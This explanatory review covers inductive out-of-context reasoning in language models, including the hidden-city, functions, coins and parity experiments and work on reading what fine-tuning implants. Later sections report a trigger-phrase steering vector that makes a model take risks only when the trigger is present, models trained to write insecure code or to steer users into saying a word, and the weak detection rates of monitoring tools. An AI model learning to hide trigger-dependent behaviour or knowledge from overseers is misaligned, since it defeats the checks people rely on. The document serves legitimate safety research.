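# Inductive out-of-context reasoning: whether language models can infer and state facts their training data only implies

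## The question and the hidden-city experiment

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to infer a fact from indirect evidence scattered across its training data, and later to state or use that fact when none of the evidence is in its prompt. Researchers study it to find out whether a model can still learn and state a fact after a developer deletes every statement of it from the training data but leaves in other text that bears on it. Developers who hope to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data need this to happen rarely or never.

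*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) named the ability and tested for it. In the best-known experiment, the researchers trained a chat model on distances between real cities and a place called "City 50337". The training documents never gave the place's real name, Paris. The model still learned to name such hidden cities more than half the time.

### Definitions and the history of the term

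A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to fit a body of text. Pretraining uses a large, varied collection of text, and fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. When the model is in use, its weights stay fixed and it works from its context window, which holds the prompt and its reply so far. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes in that window before it answers. In-context learning is learning from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

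Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a language model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but neither the reasoning steps nor the evidence from training appears in the prompt or the output. Someone who reads the whole context window sees only a question and an answer.

One form of out-of-context reasoning is multi-hop deduction, which combines known facts. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and requiring an immediate answer. The model has to combine Swift's birth year, 1989, with that year's winner, Camilo José Cela. Its training data presumably states both facts explicitly and lacks only the link between them. In the inductive form, no document comes close to stating the conclusion. Each document offers an observation that would fit many possible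 facts, and the model has to aggregate many observations to narrow these to one.

The phrase "out-of-context" comes from a 2023 workshop paper by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. In the fuller version, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. Some training documents linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and separate documents contained questions and answers about "xyz". A model that used the link had to draw on information from outside the prompt, so the researchers called this out-of-context learning to distinguish it from in-context learning.

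In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. A model reasons out of context when a training document influences its response to a prompt, even though seeing how the two are related takes a sophisticated understanding of both. They acknowledged that they had not defined "sophisticated" rigorously. Their test used an invented company, Latent AI, and its invented chatbot, Pangolin, which answers in German. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of such chatbots, then tested whether a model would reply in German when the prompt asked for Latent AI's response to a question about the weather. Models trained on the descriptions alone failed. When the researchers added about 300 paraphrases of each description, models succeeded if they needed only one fact and partly succeeded if they had to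 combine two.

In current usage, as Evans describes it in the 2026 primer, reasoning is out-of-context if it is absent from the context window, whichever document the knowledge came from, though Evans notes that other definitions remain in the literature. The worry about deleted facts is older than the city experiment. In a December 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) suggested that models might guess facts that people had deliberately left out of the training set. The Pangolin experiment could not settle whether they can, because its training documents explicitly stated both necessary facts.

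### The formal setup

Treutlein and colleagues begin with a hidden fact, or latent, which they write as z. It is one value out of a set Z of possible values. A process φ_T turns the hidden fact into training documents, and a process φ_E turns the same fact into test questions:

- training documents: d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ∈ D, with D ~ φ_T(z)
- test questions: Q ~ φ_E(z)

The researchers fine-tune a model on D and then ask it the questions in Q, with no items from D in the prompt. The questions must differ in form from the documents, so that skill at the training task is not enough to answer them. They must also depend on z, so that a model can do well only if it has learned z from the documents. Some are reflection questions, which ask directly for the hidden fact, while others ask for something that follows from it.

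In the Locations task, the hidden fact z is which real city a codename stands for. The training data D gives distances and compass directions, while the test questions in Q are about names, countries and food. D never mentions France or French cooking, so the model also needs knowledge from pretraining to answer questions about a French city correctly. The researchers built four other tasks in the same way, with functions, coin biases and logical values as the hidden facts.

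### From distances to a city

The researchers hid five cities at once: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They gave each a codename made of "City" and five random digits. They compared every hidden city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, because a close neighbour would have made the problem trivial. They chose each known city by drawing a country at random and taking its most populous city not yet in the set, to keep countries with many cities from dominating.

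Each document is a short exchange. It opens with an instruction, the same in training and testing, that describes the model as an assistant at a GPS company that encodes real cities under ID numbers. A question follows, such as the distance in kilometres between Santiago and City 50337, and then the reply, 11,800 kilometres. Other documents give directions, for instance that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. Training fits the model only to the replies. The instruction helps the model by establishing that the ID number stands for a city, so the model only has to infer which one.

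The researchers deliberately made the distances imprecise by adding a random error of up to 200 km either way, converting half of the figures to miles, and rounding to the nearest hundred. The error prevents the model from matching a figure exactly to a distance it memorised in pretraining. They also phrased each question in five ways, much as Berglund and colleagues had paraphrased their chatbot descriptions. For each hidden city, 500 comparisons, each with two kinds of question in five phrasings, make 5,000 documents. Another 45 documents relate it to the hidden cities themselves, bringing the total for all five sets to 25,225.

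A single distance is not enough to identify the city. All the points 11,800 km from Santiago form a circle on the globe, and given the added error, London, Rome and Brisbane fit the figure as well as Paris does. A document that puts City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney rules out Brisbane and Rome, but not London, whose distances to Santiago and Sydney are within a few tens of kilometres of those of Paris. A distance to Kinshasa distinguishes the two, because Kinshasa is about 6,050 km from Paris and nearly 6,400 km from London. USGS's *Triangulation to Locate an Earthquake* shows the same method, with a circle drawn around each seismometer and the epicentre where all the circles meet.

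The random error makes each circle a band about 400 km wide, so a dependable answer needs many of them. Someone using ordinary statistics on all 500 distances in the dataset could expect to place the city to within roughly ten kilometres. But the model never processes all the distances together. Training passes through the shuffled documents once, in batches of 32, and each batch shifts the weights slightly, so whatever the model learns about City 50337 has to build up in the weights over the run.

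### Results

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model now several generations old. They did ten runs, each with new codenames, comparison cities and phrasings. They first tested the models on the training task, using cities left out of the fine-tuning data. For each distance they took the median of 100 sampled replies as the model's prediction, and they scored each run by its median error. For cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, the error averaged 283 km across the runs. Predictions were worse for nearer cities, probably because the model had trouble producing distances shorter than those it had trained on. Its compass directions were 100% accurate.

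The researchers then asked the model questions that were not in its training data. When they asked which city a codename stood for, without offering options, the model gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. They estimated this from 100 sampled replies per question, excluding refusals.

The food question adds a step, because the model must get from the codename to a country and then from the country to a dish. For Paris, one version offered boeuf bourguignon alongside Beef Wellington and specialities of Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany. The researchers kept only dishes that GPT-3.5 could already match to the right country, so that a wrong answer would not simply reflect a failure to link dishes to countries. When the other options were foods from nearby countries, the model put 57% probability on the correct dish, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options.

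Success at this second step fits a later finding by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024). In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they found that models failed to combine two facts that were both new from fine-tuning, but could combine a new fact with one they already knew. The food question is the easier kind, because only the identity of City 50337 is new and the model already knows the link between France and boeuf bourguignon.

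The group fine-tuned GPT-4 five times on the same data, and it did better throughout. Its distance error was about 180 km, and it was much better at answering questions about the hidden cities. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the task on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They had negligible success when they tuned all of the model's layers, but some success when they tuned only one.

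### What the baselines rule out

Paris is a likely answer to almost any question about an unnamed city, so a model could answer correctly only because it already tends to say Paris. Treutlein and colleagues used different baselines for the two question formats.

The researchers tested the model on the multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning it. If the right option stood out by its size or fame, the model would tend to choose it even without fine-tuning, so this score measures how well it can do from those cues alone. They also varied the wrong options, and each set makes a different shortcut useless.

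| Wrong options | When the hidden city is Paris | Knowledge that is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
| The other hidden cities | São Paulo, New York City, Lagos, Tokyo | Which five cities are in the dataset |
| Very populous cities | Shanghai, Kinshasa, Lagos, Istanbul | That the answer is a big city |
| Capitals of nearby countries | Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin, London | The rough region |
| Cities in the same country | Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon, Nice | The country |

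For the nearby-country options, the researchers used the countries closest to Belgium, a group in which France is one neighbour among several. If the options were France and its own neighbours, even an untrained model would do well, because models tend to pick the country in the middle. The researchers also asked every question with its five options in all 120 orders, which cancels any preference for a particular letter. The fine-tuned models beat the untrained one, including on the nearby capitals and the cities of the same country.

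Untrained models mostly refuse to answer when there are no options, because they have no information about "City 50337", and a baseline made of refusals would be too easy to beat. For these questions, the researchers instead shuffled the codenames and measured how often the fine-tuned model answered "Paris" when asked about any of the five, whether or not Paris was correct. A model that named Paris regardless of the codename would score as well on this baseline as on the real question. A model that had learned the five cities but not which codename belonged to which would average 20% on both, well below the 56% result.

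The researchers concluded that the model probably infers the city during fine-tuning, rather than storing the distances and working out the city when questioned. Their evidence is indirect. They put up to 200 of the most informative documents directly into GPT-3.5's prompt and allowed no chain of thought, and the model did not beat its baseline on any of the Locations questions. If it could not find the city with the distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so by recalling them within a single answer.

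### Ankara and Istanbul

All five hidden cities are large and famous. Treutlein and colleagues chose such cities because, when they hid Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul. Adding distances to nearby cities within Turkey did not correct the error, which they attribute to a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities. They report that the model could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

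The 56% figure therefore applies to hidden facts that a model is already inclined to state. The baselines do not fully correct for this. Before fine-tuning, a model has no information about where City 50337 is, so its bias toward famous names is spread across cities worldwide. A fine-tuned model that has learned only the city's approximate location can choose the most famous of the few remaining candidates, which is the right answer for Paris, Tokyo or Lagos. However, the model can distinguish London from Paris, which are both famous and about 340 km apart, and this shows that it has learned more than the general region.

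Some reliance on prior expectations is reasonable when there is little evidence, but GPT-3.5 had more than enough to tell Ankara from Istanbul. The cities are about 350 km apart, and the training documents gave several hundred distances with errors of at most 200 km, plus rounding. GPT-3.5 extracted enough information from the documents to pick the right famous city, but far less than they contained.

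## Functions, coins and parities: what models could state and where they failed

In the hidden-city experiment, GPT-3.5 had an advantage because every correct answer was a famous name. It lacked this advantage in the other four tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, where the hidden facts were arithmetic rules, probabilities, and ones and zeros. It could still state many of these facts, but its success varied widely, sometimes between two facts that look equally easy.

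### Functions

In the Functions task, the hidden fact is an arithmetic rule, such as "add 14" or "divide by 3 and round down". The researchers used 19 rules and gave each a codename of six random lowercase letters. A typical document is a short Python program that runs one function on one whole number between −99 and 98, followed by the output. One program prints `kwoats(-75)`, and the output is −19. Many rules fit that pair, including "add 56" and the correct one, "divide by 4 and round down". To tell them apart, the model needs the function's outputs for other inputs, which are in other documents.

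The training set has 96,000 documents. About half are single input-output pairs, enough to show each function at each input about 13 times. A model could therefore do well in training by memorising a table of outputs. In the main test, the model has to write a Python definition of the function, which no such table contains, and the researchers run the code to check it. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, though it struggled with those that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. It could also pick out the correct plain-English description of a function and say whether the function returns whole numbers, decimals or true/false values.

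The model could also invert functions, for example by giving an input for which the output is −76. This result was not guaranteed, because earlier research had found that models that learn "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A", a failure called the "reversal curse". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model avoids the problem here because it learns a simple rule and had already learned in pretraining how to invert such rules.

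Rules like x + 14 are common in computer code, so pretraining may have included many examples. To test whether the model's success depended on these examples, the researchers trained models on a second set of functions that add or subtract constants of up to 1,000. The models could define and invert these functions too, including x + 883.

GPT-3.5 gave the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not state which. The researchers do not know why the results for the two functions differ. They list the other functions in the training mix and the way the model splits text into pieces as possible causes, and warn that results for individual functions are noisy.

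Models were weakest when a question involved two hidden functions. They beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when they had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20 when they had to add or subtract two outputs. Because these tasks were otherwise too hard, the researchers used half of the training documents to train models on combinations of eight functions, then tested them on functions they had only seen singly. No other kind of test in the study included training on similar examples. The small gain in applying one function to another's output agrees with *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, in which models failed to combine two facts when they had learned both through fine-tuning.

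A follow-up analysis found that how well models predicted a function's outputs was only weakly related to how well they defined it. Across fine-tuned models and functions, the correlation between accuracy on inputs outside the training range and success at writing the definition was about 0.16. One model predicted the outputs of 1.75x outside the training range with 82% accuracy, but the definitions it wrote included 2x, 2.8x and 3.5x.

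### Coins

The hidden fact in the Coins task is how often a simulated coin lands heads. Each document reports a single flip, in which a program prints `KLS.flip()` and the reply is "H". This is much weaker evidence than an example of a function, which always gives the same output for a given input and so can be identified from a handful of examples. Each run has four coins with neutral names such as KLS. Two are fair, one favours heads, and one favours tails to the same degree. The favoured side comes up 70% of the time in half of the runs and 80% in the other half. Each coin has 1,500 documents, in 15 different forms.

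Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin takes many flips. Treutlein and colleagues calculated the minimum for being right 90% of the time, assuming that both kinds of coin are equally likely to begin with. The answer is 122. In 122 flips, a 70% coin gives about 85 heads on average and an 80% coin about 98. The best rule draws the line near 75%, and calls the coin an 80% coin if it gives 92 heads or more. A 70% coin gets that many by luck about 11% of the time, and an 80% coin falls short about 8% of the time. The average error is then just under 10%:

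½ × P(92 or more heads | 0.7) + ½ × P(91 or fewer heads | 0.8) ≈ ½ × 0.11 + ½ × 0.08 < 0.10

With fewer flips, the likely results of the two coins overlap more, so the error is larger. Cutting the error to 5% takes 200 flips. A model that reliably distinguishes the two coins must therefore have combined evidence from more than a hundred documents.

One test question tells the model that someone flipped the coin KLS 100 times, and asks whether 70 heads or 80 heads is more likely. Every model preferred 80, whichever coin it had trained on, but models trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all 8 GPT-4 runs, so the models had learned the difference between the coins. But this classification relies on comparing models, so someone with only one of them could not have learned the coin's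 bias by asking the model.

The models had also learned biases stronger than the true ones. When predicting flips, they gave the favoured side a probability of about 97% for an 80% coin and about 82% for a 70% coin. This might explain why models trained on a 70% coin answered 80, which is closer to the 82% they had learned. The researchers tested this by rescoring the models' own estimates of the bias against the learned values instead of the true ones. GPT-4's score rose but GPT-3.5's fell, so the test was inconclusive. The researchers suspect that the exaggeration comes either from the human-feedback training given to chat models, which can distort a model's probabilities, or from some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

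Questions about the direction of the bias were easier. In one, the model has to bet either 25 or 75 on heads, and should bet 75 only if the coin favours heads. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on these questions but could not tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did well at both.

### Parity Learning

Each coin flip shifts the estimate of the bias a little. In the Parity Learning task, the hidden facts are the values of eight variables, each either 0 or 1, and each variable's codename is five random capital letters. A document gives 1 if the sum of several variables is odd and 0 if it is even, so on its own it may provide no information about any single variable's value.

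A smaller case with three variables shows how the evidence works. Suppose that X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 0. Someone who does not know this starts with eight possible combinations, and three documents are enough to find the right one:

| Document | Combinations of X1, X2, X3 that still fit |
|---|---|
| X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | 100, 010, 001, 111 |
| X1 + X2 is odd | 100, 010 |
| X2 + X3 is even | 100 |

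After the first document, each variable is still as likely to be 1 as 0. Only the combination of documents reveals the values.

The real documents are harder to use. Each sum has four to six terms and can repeat a variable, in which case pairs cancel out. One document adds ZAQMU twice, NMHML three times and HKDHS once, so it shows only whether NMHML and HKDHS are equal. Only sums of five terms can distinguish the right answer from its mirror image, in which every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1, because changing an even number of terms does not change whether the sum is odd or even.

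After training on 32,000 such documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80% when the researchers asked for it directly in Python or English, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could also use the values in other ways, such as dividing a variable by 3 or working out which of two words a program would print. For several of these tests, the researchers put a few solved examples with other variables in the prompt. Fine-tuning only on ones and zeros had made the model worse at giving other kinds of answers, and the examples helped it recover.

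### Mixture of Functions

In the tasks above, every hidden fact has a codename, and a model might learn the fact by linking that name to something it already knows. Treutlein and colleagues designed the Mixture of Functions task to test whether models can learn a hidden fact that has no codename. For each run, they picked two functions from a list of five: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, half of x rounded down, and the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each document uses one of the two, chosen at random, and shows three inputs with their outputs. In one, −26 becomes −78, −96 becomes −288, and 93 becomes 279. No document names a function or mentions that there are two.

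GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly from 6,000 documents. The researchers then showed it a prompt in the same format with the outputs blanked out, and asked which of the five functions could have produced the missing outputs. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the two correct functions. Scores were poor but above the baseline, which was how often models chose the same pair regardless of their training. Models also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were, or for the largest or smallest output that a given input could produce.

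So a codename is not necessary, although the evidence is weaker than for the other tasks because the prompts always had much the same format. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have attached what it learned to that format rather than to a codename.

### Learning from the prompt instead

For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 training documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that they had not fine-tuned and asked it the same questions. On average, it did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. It essentially failed on Coins and Parity Learning, as it had on Locations, but it beat the baselines on Functions and Mixture of Functions. It was also better than the fine-tuned models at applying one function to the output of another.

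Lack of evidence does not explain the failures. In principle, 200 flips are enough to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 95% reliability, and eight well-chosen sums are enough to find all eight parity variables. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference to the scores.

But without chain of thought, the model could not count the heads or solve the sums in writing. The researchers had also chosen the tasks to demonstrate learning by fine-tuning, and did not try to optimize the prompts. In preliminary trials, GPT-4 learned better from the prompt than GPT-3.5 on all the tasks. The researchers do not claim that fine-tuning is better in general, and the comparison gives no reason to think so. It does show that GPT-3.5 had difficulty solving these problems without written reasoning, even with the evidence in the prompt.

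### Larger and newer models

The researchers tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out Functions because of the cost, and GPT-4 had a higher average score on all four. On Coins, Parity Learning and Mixture of Functions, the two models did about equally well at the training task, so a better fit to the training data doesn't fully explain GPT-4's advantage. Its size may not explain it either, because OpenAI could have built or fine-tuned the two models differently.

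Results for Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, are another reason to be cautious about the effect of model size. The researchers trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the parity task. The smaller model did better when asked directly for the variables' values, while the larger one did better when it had to use a value inside a program.

All of these results date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Coins, Parity Learning or Mixture of Functions on a 2025 or 2026 model, and Evans's 2026 reading list does not include one. The closest thing to a replication is by Wang and colleagues, who tested Functions and Locations on Gemma 3 12B. When they trained the model on the function 3x + 2, it had almost no success on the test questions if they tuned every layer, but high accuracy if they tuned a single early layer, probably because this kept it from fitting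 the training data too closely. A failure on one of these tasks may therefore reflect how researchers trained the model rather than what it can learn.

There is better evidence that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions that chain known facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%, which rose to 60% and 34% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. With the same filler, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning mode, so he used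 a workaround. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%.

OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra does better. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried 24 prompts on it and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each. He puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. He calls the test unsystematic, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

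These multi-hop scores do not measure induction from scattered evidence, because the training data presumably states each fact in a question outright. Being able to chain more facts together does not help a model that never formed the hidden fact. It could help a model use a hidden fact it has learned, as when it goes from a codename to a country to a dish, but this is uncertain because the multi-hop tests use only facts from pretraining.

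## What training changes inside the model, and whether it can be detected

Soon after the 2024 results appeared, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered a simple explanation for them. A chat model can already write "x − 176" in Python, invert it and describe it in English, so something inside the model must represent that rule. In his account, a meaningless codename at first activates all such representations by a tiny, random amount. Each training example slightly strengthens the codename's link to the representations that help predict the answer. After thousands of examples, the codename strongly activates the right one, so the model can do with the codename whatever it could already do with the rule.

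On this account, evidence for the rule accumulates during training without the model explicitly evaluating it. Each example, such as `kwoats(-75)`, strengthens the codename's link to every rule that fits it, but over many examples only the link to the correct rule keeps getting stronger. Byrnes therefore doubted that "reasoning" was the right word, unless a model reasons every time it produces text. He added that the rule need not have appeared in pretraining, because the model can also represent new combinations, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate.

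Treutlein and colleagues agreed that this could explain their results, but replied that models learn the training task far more reliably than they learn to state the hidden fact. If fine-tuning only had to build one link, a model that can predict a function's outputs should also be able to define the function, and often it could not. The team had themselves suspected that models learn an internal representation of each codename that encodes the hidden value. This representation could not be tied to one exact string, because models recognised a codename with or without a space before it, which changes how the model splits the text. Models could also give the codename when provided with the value.

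### One direction for every token

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public. A language model represents each token, or piece of text, as a vector of thousands of numbers, its activations, and revises that vector in a series of layers. The layers do this by multiplying it by weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

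h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here x is the input vector, h is the output vector, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r, which Wang and colleagues set to 64, is the width of the thin matrices A and B. The adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the output. Because this term depends on x, a rank-64 adapter can push different tokens in different directions within a 64-dimensional space.

To find out whether it did, the researchers trained an adapter on a single layer and collected 40 of these contributions. Half came from the last 20 tokens of a training example and half from the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They then compared every pair by cosine similarity:

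cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|)

The value is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in 64 dimensions, its absolute value is typically about 0.1. For nearly all of the 780 pairs, it was close to 1. The adapter used only one of the 64 dimensions available to it, even on the passage about Nelson, though it could still vary the strength of the push from token to token or reverse it.

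A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to push the model towards a concept. If the adapter acts like a steering vector, a steering vector should be able to replace it. The researchers first extracted the shared direction from the adapter and added it to the original model. On the function 3x + 2, adding it in the early layers reproduced some of the generalization, though it worked less well and less consistently than the adapter.

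They then trained steering vectors directly, starting with a random vector and adjusting it to fit the training documents without changing the model's weights. These vectors matched or beat the adapters on Functions, Locations, and a third task from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025). In that task, a model learns to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, from examples that don't label the options as risky or safe, and then has to say which it prefers. Since the weights had not changed, whatever the model used to turn the vector into a Python definition or a city name was there before training, as Byrnes had claimed.

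Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found much the same with a single new word. They froze Gemma 3 4B and trained only the new word's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents it. The training prompts used the word to ask for a certain kind of answer, and the sample replies were all of that kind, such as single sentences or flattery. The model could then often describe what the word meant. To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word. Across seven concepts, the word moved the model's replies 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples, and the model's descriptions moved them 83% of the way.

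Training embeddings alone can also capture relations between unnamed items. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues added tokens for such items to Llama 3 8B and trained only their embeddings, using questions such as whether one item is smaller than another. On new questions about order, equality and subsets, the model averaged 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 49%. It did not clearly beat guessing when the training data contained only the minimum needed to work out the answers. When the researchers averaged the embeddings from ten runs, the ordered items lay along a curve like the one formed by the model's embeddings of ordinary numbers.

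### What the codename account leaves open

The evidence for a single direction comes from experiments with adapters on one layer. With adapters on every layer, a common setup, Gemma barely generalized on Functions and Locations, so there was little generalization to explain. GPT-3.5 did generalize, but it was fine-tuned through an OpenAI service whose workings are not public, so nobody outside the company can check whether it also learned a steering vector.

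Many different vectors can evidently make a model treat a codename as a particular city or function. If training links "City 50337" to Paris, the obvious vector is the model's activations for "Paris" minus its activations for the codename, and this vector works in early layers. But the vectors that training found had very low cosine similarity with it, and when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, the new vector had little similarity with the old one. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar with words. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that meant single-sentence answers, it gave "lack". Few people would see the connection, but asking for a "lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16.

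For Functions and Locations, the researchers also added the trained vectors only at the codename's tokens. This shows that changing how a model represents a codename is enough to produce the generalization. Ordinary fine-tuning may work differently, since this design allowed no other kind of change. In the original experiments, a model also had to distinguish five cities or 19 functions. It could not do that with one vector added equally to every token and would need something closer to a separate vector for each codename.

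The Mixture of Functions task has no codename to attach a vector to, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. Byrnes suggested that the prompt's format, or perhaps any input at all, activates the concept instead. But the concept would have to be odd, such as "either x + 5 or 3x, chosen at random", and the models could also report the number of functions. A result from Wang and colleagues makes the suggestion slightly more plausible. They trained a fixed vector to make a model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and it worked almost perfectly on prompts like those in training. The vector seems to do this by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, so even a fixed vector can have effects that depend on the prompt. However, the model could not report that it had a trigger, so this was not out-of-context reasoning.

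### Why training generalizes at all

Steering vectors do not explain why a model learns something more general when it could fit its training documents by memorising them. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical answer for a related problem. Suppose a model learns from its training documents that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, but learns only that Raul lives in Paris. If it has associated living in Paris with speaking French, it will answer that Raul speaks French.

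The researchers built a very small model with one layer of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A value matrix and an output matrix together determine what information the layer moves. The researchers trained one version with two separate matrices and another with the two merged into one. Both versions can represent the same solutions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

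The difference lies in which solution training prefers among those that fit. A simplified table shows how:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

With a merged matrix, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 if the missing entry is 0 and 4 if it is 1, so the entry stays at 0. With separate matrices, training favours the smallest sum of singular values (the nuclear norm), which is low when the rows repeat a pattern. This sum is about 2.24 if the entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so training fills in the 1.

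The arithmetic is the same if the second column is "codes in Java", but the inference about Raul is then baseless. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one real association, between cities and languages, and four invented ones, such as between sports and kinds of music. They measured where each model ranked the correct answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. A model that could only narrow the candidates to the five of the right type would average 2. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for the real association. For the invented ones it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, and was below 2 in 17 of 20 cases. The models therefore learned most of the invented associations too, though less well.

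This work concerns the implications of facts stated outright in the training data, and does not show how a model combines many weak clues to infer a fact that none of them contains. But it suggests that a model's unstated conclusions will include false ones, which matters to anyone trying to find out what a model has learned.

### Reading the data, the weights and the activations

A developer cannot find Paris by reading documents that never name it. Software could calculate the city from the distances, but someone would first have to suspect that the distances identify a city.

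Wang and colleagues instead tried to interpret the steering vectors with the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final output and lists the words it makes most likely. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The list for the Tokyo vector contained fragments such as "teger" and "URI", and nothing about Japan. The vectors for functions were no easier to interpret.

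*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The average difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the model. But the trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, so clues scattered through a large and varied training set would probably leave little trace.

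In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. One of their tests is close to inductive out-of-context reasoning. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", that never appeared in its training data. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. It often guesses wrong and doesn't indicate when it is unsure.

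In the most direct attempt so far, *Imprint Reader* (September 2026), Chen, Lin and Shao trained a version of Qwen3-14B to describe what another copy of the model had learned, given only the change in that copy's weights. They used only facts that the copy could answer questions about after fine-tuning but not before, so a failure could not mean that the copy had learned nothing. In 100 attempts at each, the reader gave at least one correct description for 2% of new facts and 16% of new behaviours. The answers that the copies trained on contained these facts, and a fact that the training data only implies is unlikely to be easier to read from the weights.

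### Asking the model

Betley and colleagues showed in *Tell me about yourself* that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behaviour that their training data demonstrated but never described. They trained models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model steers the user into saying a particular word without saying it first. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on open models to find the smallest change that produces such descriptions. The table gives the share of answers that correctly reported the behaviour.

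| Learned behaviour | Rank-32 adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | One trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

A rank-1 adapter can shift a model's activations only along one line, so these results extend those of Wang and colleagues to two more tasks. They also raise the same doubt about whether the answers show self-knowledge. One question asked whether the model prefers risk or safety, and a shift towards the idea of risk would produce the answer "risk" without any self-knowledge. Consistent with this, the directions for risk and for insecure code were unrelated. When Bozoukov and colleagues used a vector from one task on the other, only 10% to 22% of answers reported the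 second task's behaviour. For monitoring, whether the answer is correct matters more than whether it reflects self-knowledge.

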